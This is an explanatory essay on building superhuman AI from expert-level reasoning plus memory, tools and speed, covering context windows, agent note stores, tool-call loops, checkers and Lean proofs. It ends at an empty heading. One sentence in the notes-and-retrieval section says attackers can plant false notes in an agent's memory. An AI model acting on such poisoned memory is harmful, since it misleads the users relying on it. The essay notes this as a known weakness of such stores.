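# Superhuman AI built from human-level reasoning, vast memory, software tools and speed

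## The idea: keep the reasoning at human level and improve everything around it

An artificial intelligence far more capable than people is usually called a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established much of the field's vocabulary, used the term for a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about, a definition quoted by the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*. This definition specifies how well a system must perform but not how it gets there. A system might reason better than any person ever has, or it might reason about as well as a very good human reasoner but remember far more and finish a month of human work in an afternoon.

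A thought experiment isolates this second route. It starts with a *human-level reasoner*, a thinking component as good as a top human expert in the problem's field, but no better. At any single step, such as choosing an approach or noticing that a lemma is false, it does what the best living specialist would do with the same information. The reasoner then gets an encyclopaedic memory and direct use of software, from calculators to search engines, and it runs much faster than a brain. The reasoner and these additions together form the *assembled system*.

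Holding the reasoning at human level shows how much of superintelligence requires qualitatively better reasoning. Some writers think that none of it does, and that only the memory, tools and speed are ever superhuman. If they are even partly right, then once machines reason at expert level, superhuman performance requires only more hardware and better engineering, not further discoveries about reasoning. If they are wrong, the system would stay stuck on some problems however long it ran.

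The reasoner can't be separated perfectly from its equipment. In a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information and suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that people can only work out by plodding calculation. A large enough memory would then start to look like better reasoning. The tidiest rule is to hold the reasoner's skill at each step fixed and let memory change the information available to it. Any resulting gain in understanding then counts as an effect of memory.

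### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum). A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many general domains. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). Bostrom explained this last form by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals.

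The assembled system is what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, except that it starts from the mind of a top expert rather than a typical human. If it runs as thousands of copies, it is also a collective superintelligence. The thought experiment's rules exclude only one form, quality superintelligence.

That exclusion may matter less than it seems. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom held that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but share the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually create the others. An assembled system that could not solve some problem might still do the research that leads to a mind that could. But this assumes that human-level research, done quickly, can discover how to build a better mind, which nobody has shown.

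Speeding up one mind also has different effects from adding more minds. In an example from the same summary, someone running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Groups need tasks that can be split into parts, and their members have to spend time communicating. Groups bring a variety of approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

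### Amodei's "powerful AI"

The best-known specification of a system like this comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei introduced the term "powerful AI" in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the full list in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Set beside the thought experiment, it looks like this:

| What Amodei asks for | What the thought experiment grants |
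|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields; can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch | Reasoning equal to a top expert's, never above it |
| All the interfaces of a person working remotely (text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard, internet), with more skill than the most capable humans | The same interfaces and specialised software, with top-human skill |
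| Works alone on tasks of hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification as a good employee would | The same |
| Has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | The same |
| Runs as millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | The speed; copies only as another use for the same hardware |
| Copies work separately or together, some of them fine-tuned for particular jobs | The same, wherever copies come in |

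Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The speed figure comes from how fast AI systems handled text in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word page, 60 times as long as the AI. A person who types 40 words a minute needs over twelve minutes to produce one, nearly 40 times as long. The speed range therefore holds for reading and writing text, but it is less clear whether it holds for thinking a problem through. Amodei adds that the physical world or slow software may also slow the system down.

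The two ideas differ in the top row of the table. Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He asks for more of it than the best humans have, which the thought experiment rules out.

Amodei argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or intervening, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented, creative researchers. One of Amodei's examples is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene editor. An assembled system with human-level reasoning, the whole literature in memory and time to try combinations might well have developed the gene editor sooner. But Amodei also writes of what would happen if scientists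 were *smarter*, and does not separate that from there being more of them. It is therefore hard to say how much of the argument depends on extra intelligence, and the tenfold estimate does not carry over unchanged to a system whose reasoning stops at the human level.

Real systems may not stay at human-level reasoning for long, if they have not already passed it. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thought powerful AI was likely if the trends linking computing power to ability held for another year or two. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Amodei sells these systems and has an interest in their reputation, but a striking result from a current model is still weak evidence about what human-level reasoning can do with more memory, tools and speed, unless one can tell whether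 the reasoning behind it was no better than a human expert's.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve.

- Input and output speed: today's language models can take in several books in seconds.
- Internal processing speed: more computing power can make one line of thought run faster, or let more lines run side by side.
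- Working memory and memorisation: current systems have already memorised large parts of the internet, and the ceiling is probably far off.
- Independence from any particular machine: a system can move to faster or more efficient hardware, perhaps even while running.
- Lossless copying: a copy includes everything the original has learned, so operators can back a system up, pause it or start a thousand more.
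- Sharing of experience: copies can pool what they have learned, in some cases by exchanging the raw adjustments that training makes.

The first two items on this list are about speed, the third is about memory, and the rest explain why copies are easy to make. Hardly any of them concern a better kind of thought. Software tools have no entry of their own. Bostrom's older list comes closer to including them with "new modules", meaning specialized machinery that would do for engineering or programming what the visual system does for sight.

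How fast the advantages widen depends on how fast computing power grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that *effective* computing power increases tenfold each year. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10 and warn that every factor is uncertain.

Raw hardware comparisons overstate how much faster than a human an AI would think. Bostrom compared a neuron's 200 cycles a second with a microprocessor's two billion, a ratio of ten million. Amodei estimates that whole systems would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. His figure is lower mainly because a large model performs billions of arithmetic operations to write roughly each word.

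High bandwidth may even be a drawback. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information, and that a machine without this limit might never need to form them. They reply that training on human writing seems to give models human abstractions to at least some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

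### Models, agents and harnesses

Today's candidate for the reasoner is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It processes text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word, and writes them one at a time, each depending on the text before it. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model processes billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, which makes the reward reliable. Ordinary use afterwards does not change the weights.

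Many models write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The same report gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and confidently defended it. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Longer thinking uses more tokens, so the speed at which a model produces them matters a lot.

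The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at one time, and it serves as the model's working memory. A bare model keeps nothing between calls. It answers and stops, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out, and it can request a tool but cannot run one. The *harness*, the software around the model, runs the tools. It loads instructions, tool descriptions and any saved notes into the context window and calls the model. The model writes its reasoning and then a request in a fixed format, for example to run a program. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the task is finished or the harness stops the loop. The model and harness together make an *agent*. Some engineers call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding" and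 use "harness" only for the loop, but the wider sense is common, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses it.

In today's AI systems, memory is spread across the weights, the context window and the files that the harness keeps. The model uses tools through the harness, and speed comes mostly from the chips. Reasoning is in the weights, mixed up with recall. Unlike in the thought experiment, engineers therefore cannot increase a model's knowledge while holding its reasoning at the level of a leading mathematician.

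### One problem, followed through

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, released three weeks earlier, solved a question that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) opens with the words "Shock! Shock!"

The problem concerns a cube of points, *m* along each side, that wraps around so that a step off one face lands on the opposite face. Each point has three one-way arrows, one to the next point along each axis, which makes 3*m*³ arrows in all. The question is whether the arrows can be divided into three Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point exactly once.

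Each route must leave each point once, so a solution assigns the three arrows at every point to the three routes, one arrow per route. There are six ways to do that at one point and 6 to the power *m*³ ways overall, about 10²¹ for *m* = 3 and 10⁹⁷ for *m* = 5. Checking the arrows locally does not help, because an assignment that seems fine at every point can still form short loops. According to *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026), Knuth had solved *m* = 3 by hand and a friend had found solutions up to *m* = 16, but they had no general rule.

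Filip Stappers guided Claude through the search. Engineer's Codex reports that it took about an hour and 31 explorations, and ended in a construction for every odd *m*. At that speed, each exploration took about two minutes, while a person who needed a day for each would have taken a month. Claude also drew on ready-made concepts from memory. It recast the cube as a Cayley digraph, a standard way of drawing an algebraic group as a network, then cut it into layers and looked for rules that pick an arrow from a point's coordinates alone. A short program can check a construction for a small *m* by tracing the three routes and counting the points they visit.

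The weak part was the record-keeping that a good harness should handle. Stappers had to remind the model repeatedly to write down its progress and restart sessions that crashed, and the search state was lost several times.

The case does not show whether Claude reasoned at or above human level. A specialist could have made each change of viewpoint, and 31 quick attempts might be enough to explain the success. But Knuth, who is about as expert as anyone in this field, had not found the rule, and he credits Claude with "creative problem solving". According to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, Knuth wrote the proof himself and, in generalising the result, found exactly 760 "Claude-like" solutions, none of them more beautiful than the one Claude had found.

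## Memory: what encyclopaedic recall adds and where it fails

Claude's knowledge of mathematics helped it with Knuth's cube, but its record of its own search was poor. Most current systems can likewise recall more about the world than anyone alive, up to the date their training ended, but they recall their own recent work poorly.

An AI system can keep information in four places:

| Place | How information gets in | How it comes out | How much it holds | How it fails |
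|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training on text that repeats a fact many times | The text so far triggers it, with no lookup | Terabytes, for the largest models | Rare facts go missing, and the model may invent substitutes |
| Context window | A user or the harness puts text in front of the model | The model can draw on any part of it at each step | Up to about a million tokens | Accuracy drops as the text grows, and the contents vanish afterwards |
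| Notes and retrieval | The model or harness saves text to files or a database | A search copies a few items into the context window | As much as the disks hold | The search misses things, and notes go out of date |
| Updates to the weights | Further training after release | As with other knowledge in the weights | A share of the same terabytes | New learning can damage old |

### Knowledge in the weights

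A model's weights are numbers called parameters, and each can store a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and found that the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter (*How much do language models memorize?*).

AI companies rarely disclose how many parameters their models have. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated the numbers from what the models know. Li compiled 1,400 questions about facts that can't be worked out by reasoning, such as the year a minor museum opened, and sorted them into seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 models of known size, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. From this trend, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters and Claude Fable 5 about 3.5 trillion, though either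 estimate could be wrong by a factor of three. At 3.6 bits each, 4.7 trillion parameters could hold 17 trillion bits, or about two terabytes.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate of how much a person remembers. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words or music, and were tested minutes to days later. The tests could detect even vague memories, and in many of them people who had never seen the material also took the test, to show how much guessing alone would score. Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent memorising it, and got nearly two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

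So GPT-5.5 could hold something like ten thousand times as much as a person. This estimate is very rough, because Landauer's figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten and leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The models that Morris and colleagues measured were also thousands of times smaller than GPT-5.5, and a model's weights have to store grammar and skills as well as facts. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, GPT-5.5 could still hold about a hundred times as much as a person.

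Even with all that capacity, a model may not retain a particular fact, because it learns facts through repetition in the training text and tends to lose rare ones. GPT-5.5 scored 67% on Li's second-hardest level, and the best models scored only 22–28% on the hardest, partly by lucky guessing. When Li and some colleagues asked GPT-4o in 2024 about a hacking contest at a Chinese university, it recognised the contest but made up the names of the challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen real ones.

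Li's results also suggest that knowledge and reasoning can be separated to some extent. Other researchers have found that better training methods halve the model size needed for a given level of performance on reasoning tests every three and a half months. Li found no such improvement for factual knowledge across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. No training method lets a model deduce the year a museum opened, so the model has to store the date, which takes up space. Expert-level reasoning may therefore fit into smaller and smaller models, while encyclopaedic memory in the weights will still need large ones.

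### Combining facts: Swanson and fish oil

Anyone with an internet connection can look up most of what GPT-5.5 knows. Knowing it still helps, because a reasoner can only combine facts it has in mind at the same time, and you have to suspect that something matters before you look it up.

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the classic example of a hypothesis found by combining published papers. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick, that their platelets clumped too readily and that their vessels constricted too easily. Papers on diets rich in fish oil reported that the oil thinned the blood, made platelets less likely to clump and relaxed the vessels. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and hardly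 anyone read both. Swanson connected them and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it alongside another disease.

A medical student given both sets of papers could do this reasoning in a minute. The hard part was bringing the papers together. Searching for Raynaud's would not have turned up the fish-oil papers, since they did not mention it. Searching for blood viscosity would have found them, but only someone who already suspected that viscosity was the link would have tried it. A reasoner that had absorbed both literatures might have been reminded of one by the other, which would look like insight from the outside even though the reasoning was ordinary.

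A good memory makes such links possible, but picking out the useful ones takes judgement, which the thought experiment holds at the level of a top expert. Someone who knows 1,000 findings can make 499,500 pairs. Someone who knows a million can make about 500 billion, nearly all of them worthless. Knowing a thousand times more findings therefore gives a person about a million times more pairs to consider.

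A fact stored in a model's weights also plays no part in its reasoning until something in the text triggers it. A model could contain both halves of Swanson's argument and never connect them, because text about cold fingers doesn't trigger facts about fish. Writing out its reasoning gives a model more chances to retrieve a relevant fact, but the effect on recall seems modest. In Li's tests, a chain of thought improved factual accuracy for 18 of 30 models. The average change across all 30 was 2.3 percentage points, with most of the benefit on moderately obscure facts and none on the most obscure.

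### The Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive mistook recall for discovery. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, collects on a website that marks each as open or solved. The mathematician Sawhney gave ChatGPT a problem listed as open, and it replied that a published paper had already solved it. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then had it look for published solutions to other problems listed as open.

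eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes what happened next. Sellke reported that GPT-5 had turned up answers to ten problems marked as open on Bloom's site, and parts of answers to another eleven. OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, then posted that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom did not know about, and "open" on the website only meant that Bloom knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

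Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. That criticism seems unfair, since the model's reply to Sawhney mentioned a reference. Weil's post, not the model, presented old results as new. The search was also useful, because the person who knew the list best had missed those papers.

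Others soon made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof on Christmas morning 2025 for what he believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had solved the problem in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported the results of running Gemini on 700 problems marked as open. Gemini had found forgotten solutions to nine of them, about twice as many as the four it had solved itself.

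An answer that looks new is therefore weak evidence of discovery until someone has searched the literature thoroughly, and even experts miss papers. Models may also reproduce a half-remembered proof from training without any sign that they are doing so. But recall cannot explain everything. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture using tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. This is the kind of link Swanson found, though nobody knows whether the reasoning behind it stayed at human level.

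### The context window

A model can use information it encounters after training only while that information is in its context window, unless someone changes its weights. Context windows have grown quickly. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that Claude Opus 4.5 could take 200,000 tokens and that Opus 4.6 offered up to a million, at twice the price per input token for inputs over 200,000. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

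Human working memory looks tiny next to a model's context window, but comparing their sizes overstates the model's advantage. Psychologists long put the human limit at about seven items, until Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that it is three to five chunks. A chunk can be large, since a familiar theorem counts as one item to someone who knows it well. People can also keep a book open while they think, and a context window is at least partly like an open book. How much of the window a model can use matters more than the window's size.

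In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. When they extended the range from 128,000 tokens to a million, overall scores fell by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and one model lost 60.5%. Part of the average loss occurred because the testers cut the middle out of texts that were too long for a model's context window.

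The drop also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 for finding particular passages, and from 75 to 31 for retrieving the evidence needed to answer a question. But it still scored 98 out of 100 when it had to label a new example after a long series of labelled ones. A likely reason is that missing one example among thousands hardly affects the label, whereas a single passage may contain the whole answer to a retrieval question.

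Models lose more accuracy on long texts when the questions are harder. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), the strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on several easier tasks at 128,000 tokens and beyond, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, an older model, on texts that grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that required combining facts from several places, but only from 63.5% to 57% on questions with the answer in a single passage. This weakness would hinder discoveries like Swanson's, which depend on joining facts from different places.

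How well models use evidence also depends on where it appears in the context. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made the least use of evidence near the middle. Models also seem to make up more answers when documents are longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the scores of 26 models fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the length increased from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and most of the models more often made up answers about things the documents did not contain.

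Human working memory may fail in a similar way. As *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains, some psychologists think it has a fixed number of slots, while others think all items share a limited resource, so each extra item makes the rest less precise. Long contexts look more like the second account, because a million tokens can fit but the model recalls each one less precisely as more are added.

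### Notes and retrieval

The obvious remedy is to store most of the information elsewhere and retrieve only what the current step needs. *Agent Memory* (2026) describes systems that store an agent's experience as it works, search it selectively and revise it later. Mem0, for example, extracts short statements from a conversation and saves them, then searches for the most relevant ones before each new step. The store can be as large as the budget allows, but the model receives only what the search returns.

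These stores go wrong in ways that a library does not, and *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. An old summary can override fresh evidence because it matches the search better. A summary can drop a date or identifier that a later step needs. An attacker can plant a false note in an ordinary conversation, and the note may cause harm long after the conversation ends.

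Notes can be cheaper than long contexts, but they are often less accurate. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared Mem0, which stores notes, with giving GPT-5-mini the whole history, which was more accurate on two of three tests. With 100,000 tokens of history, Mem0 became cheaper after about ten exchanges.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system gets better at a job through experience, which scores like these do not show. In one of its six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar shop-review database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that remembers these quirks can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

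The researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivered:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 afresh and 55 with experience has a gain of 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. That is about what the best one achieved:

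| Model | Form of memory | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, a coding harness that condenses long histories | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad kept by the model | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
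| GPT-5.4 | Notepad kept by the model | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Most of these figures have margins of error between three and nine points, so the order near the top means little. It is clearer that experience helped every system in the table and that none got more than about a quarter of what was available. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems persist in early mistakes after feedback had exposed them. No system learned much on a task about epidemiological studies, apparently because of misleading correlations. Each task has only tens of problems, so the benchmark doesn't test how a system would do after months on a job.

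Notes can help a model even when it uses them badly. *LiveMACE* (2026) ran five models as traders in a changing market, with and without a memory store. All five had smaller extreme losses with the store, including Gemini, which wrote plenty of good notes but made the poorest use of them. GPT saved only one note, an excellent one. For some of the other models, the benefit grew during the test.

Many of these failures are failures of judgement about what to write down, when to consult the notes and when to throw them away. A human-level reasoner would presumably do better, since good scientists and lawyers manage their files well. The assembled system should therefore benefit more from a note store than these models did, though nobody has measured how much more.

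### Changing the weights

Practice changes people in a way that notes do not. A surgeon, for example, can tie a knot without looking up the steps. The nearest equivalent for a model is further training, which changes how it responds without requiring it to find and read anything first.

New training disturbs what a model has already learned. Li cites work by Chen and colleagues showing that models lose some of their facts over successive rounds of fine-tuning. Space is also limited, since every new fact has to share the same few bits per parameter. And a company that serves millions of people from one set of weights cannot easily let each customer's work change those weights.

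*RPMem* (2026) tried a compromise, a learned memory that carries information about a user between sessions as numbers instead of text. In one test, the researchers asked about users' preferences after varying amounts of intervening history. As the interval grew, the learned memory's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 74.8%, while that of LightMem, which relies on stored notes, fell from 81.3% to 73.5%. Notes were therefore much better over short intervals and slightly worse over the longest. But remembering a user's preferences falls far short of learning a profession, and Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the model's weights.

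### Does an AI need to learn on the job?

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. People disagree about whether the lack of it is a serious gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that it is in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel gave the example of a video editor, who spends months learning what Patel and the audience like, and is far more useful after six months than at the start. Patel had built language-model tools for similar work, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. They did a "seven-out-of-ten job", but Patel had no way to help them improve as an employee would, and still hired people.

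Amodei thought existing methods might be enough. Broad training already gives a model more knowledge than any employee has, and a million tokens of context can amount to days of human learning. He conceded that learning in context is "a little weaker and a little short term" compared with learning on the job. But Anthropic's engineers rarely complained that Claude hadn't worked at the company for a year, because it could learn from a single reading of the codebase what takes a new employee months. Amodei considered longer contexts an engineering problem and saw a good chance that somebody would solve continual learning itself within a year or two.

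Patel replied that programming is a special case. A codebase records in writing nearly everything a newcomer has to learn, and few other jobs have such a record. Patel also pointed out that people report models performing worse when contexts get very long.

In the tests, GPT-5.2 could still learn from labelled examples in a text of a million tokens, as Amodei's argument requires, but it lost track of particular passages, as Patel feared. The gain of 25.4% in *Continual Learning Bench* is more direct evidence against Amodei's argument, because the best system had its whole history in context and still missed most of what it could have learned.

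Capacity is probably not the main obstacle. Someone who spent six months of full-time work, about 1,000 hours, just reading would get through about 20 million tokens, far more than any window in these tests. But at Landauer's two bits per second, they would retain only about 900 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a long novel, which would fit easily into the window of Claude Opus 4.6. If Landauer's figure is anywhere near right, the valuable part of six months' experience is small, and current systems lack the ability to tell which part it is. This estimate may leave out a lot, since Landauer's experiments measured what people could recognise or recall, and an editor's sense of timing may be a skill more like riding a bicycle.

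The gap probably matters least to the assembled system in fields where people write nearly everything down, such as mathematics and programming. It matters more in work where people learn by being corrected and seldom write down the reasons for the corrections.

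## Tools: calculation, code, search and checking inside the chain of thought

Software can supply some of the corrections that a new employee would get from colleagues. When a model runs its own program, an error message can reveal a mistake within seconds, without anyone watching. Software also does things that no expert does well unaided, such as multiplying 12-digit numbers or searching millions of pages. These tools reduce the number of steps a human-level reasoner has to do itself and the number of its mistakes that go uncorrected, though its skill at each step stays the same.

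### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a model for the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits. Édouard Lucas proved in 1876 that it was not prime, but without finding any factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903, and reportedly said that they had taken "three years of Sundays". A model with access to Python, a programming language, would get them like this:

1. The model reasons in text that dividing by hand is hopeless and that a program could do it. It writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of the tool and a few lines of code, and then stops producing tokens.
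2. The harness recognises the format and runs the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off workspace where a faulty program can do little harm.
3. The program prints 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The harness copies these numbers into the context window as text, just after the request.
4. The harness calls the model again. The model now has the question, its own reasoning, the request and the result in front of it, and carries on from there. A careful model makes a second request, to multiply the two numbers.
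5. The product matches the original number, and the model gives its answer.

The factoring takes a computer less than a second. The model only had to recognise the kind of problem, write a short program and read the result, which a mathematics student could also have done. Cole needed years to find the factors, but anyone can check them in a few minutes by multiplying them with pencil and paper.

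The fourth step works best if the harness has kept the reasoning that led to the request. Otherwise the model gets a result without the plan behind the request. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company trains its models to reason privately before each tool call and keeps that reasoning in the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, the system replaces it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

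### What tools do

With tools, a model can calculate exactly, look things up, run simulations, check its work and act on the world. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, did most of these in a single game of ARC-AGI-3. This test is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played when testers used a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own code.

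The game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then one that added the rules of combat and another that predicted where the patrols would go. A fourth program compared those predictions with what appeared on the screen. Finding a route is calculation, predicting the patrols is simulation, comparing the predictions with the screen is checking, and each move sent to the game is an action.

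The maze involved nothing to look up, but in most other work a search engine supplies facts that the model's weights lack. A note store does this too, but the pages a search engine finds were written by strangers, and some are wrong.

Actions need more care than other uses of tools, because a mistake may be permanent. A model can rerun a failed calculation, but it can't unsend an email or recover a chemical sample that a laboratory robot has used up.

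### Why checking matters most

Long tasks give even a very reliable reasoner many chances to fail. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and the result depends on all of them, the chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Now add a checker that catches 95% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and let the reasoner redo every step that the checker rejects. Out of 10,000 attempts at a step, 9,900 are right and 100 are wrong, and 5 of the wrong ones slip through. So 9,900 of the 9,905 accepted steps are right, and the chance that all 100 steps are right becomes

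(9,900 ÷ 9,905)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The reasoner has to redo only about one step in a hundred. Without a checker, it would have to make about one-twentieth as many mistakes to reach a 95% chance of success. Over 1,000 steps, its chance of success is 60% with the checker and about 1 in 23,000 without it.

The timing of the check also matters. If each step had an independent 1% chance of error and a perfect checker could examine only the finished result, a 100-step task would take nearly three complete runs on average, and a 1,000-step task would take about 23,000.

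A calculator makes arithmetic steps more reliable, while a checker can improve any step whose mistakes it can detect. Checking also lets a fast system benefit from making many attempts. A reasoner with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts, but it needs a checker to tell which attempt worked.

Real checkers will usually do worse than these figures suggest, because the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. A reasoner that has misunderstood a problem will probably make the same mistake when it tries again, and a model that checks its own work may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

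Even the 95% checker works well only if the reasoner is usually right. If only one in 1,000 attempts at a hard problem succeeds, the checker would accept the one correct answer but also about 50 of the 999 wrong ones, so only about 2% of the accepted answers would be right. Hard problems therefore need a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematics has such a checker in Lean, a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and results already proved. Mathematicians writing for each other often skip steps with a word like "clearly", but Lean rejects a proof that has gaps.

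For example, a model can use Lean to check its proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean's mathematical library defines a number *a* as even if there is some number *r* such that *a* = *r* + *r*. The proof therefore starts from *a* = *r* + *r* and *b* = *s* + *s*, and has to name a number *t* and show that *a* + *b* = *t* + *t*. If the model names *r* + *s*, the equation follows from the ordinary rules for rearranging sums, and Lean accepts the proof. If the model names *r* × *s*, Lean reports an error and displays the unproved equation. The harness copies this message into the context window, and the model tries again.

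Lean turns every proof into an expression in a small logical language, and a compact program called the kernel checks that expression against a fixed set of rules. The software that helps find proofs may be enormous and full of bugs, but users have to trust only the kernel, because it checks whatever that software produces. Independent programmers can also write their own versions of the kernel to compare with it. A mathematician and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and kernel checking made it possible to confirm the proof without waiting for people to read every line.

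Lean also helps when there are too many proofs for human referees to check quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them formalised in Lean.

Lean's kernel checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean and writes "greater than zero" where it should have been "greater than one", Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original conjecture.

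### The same model with and without tools

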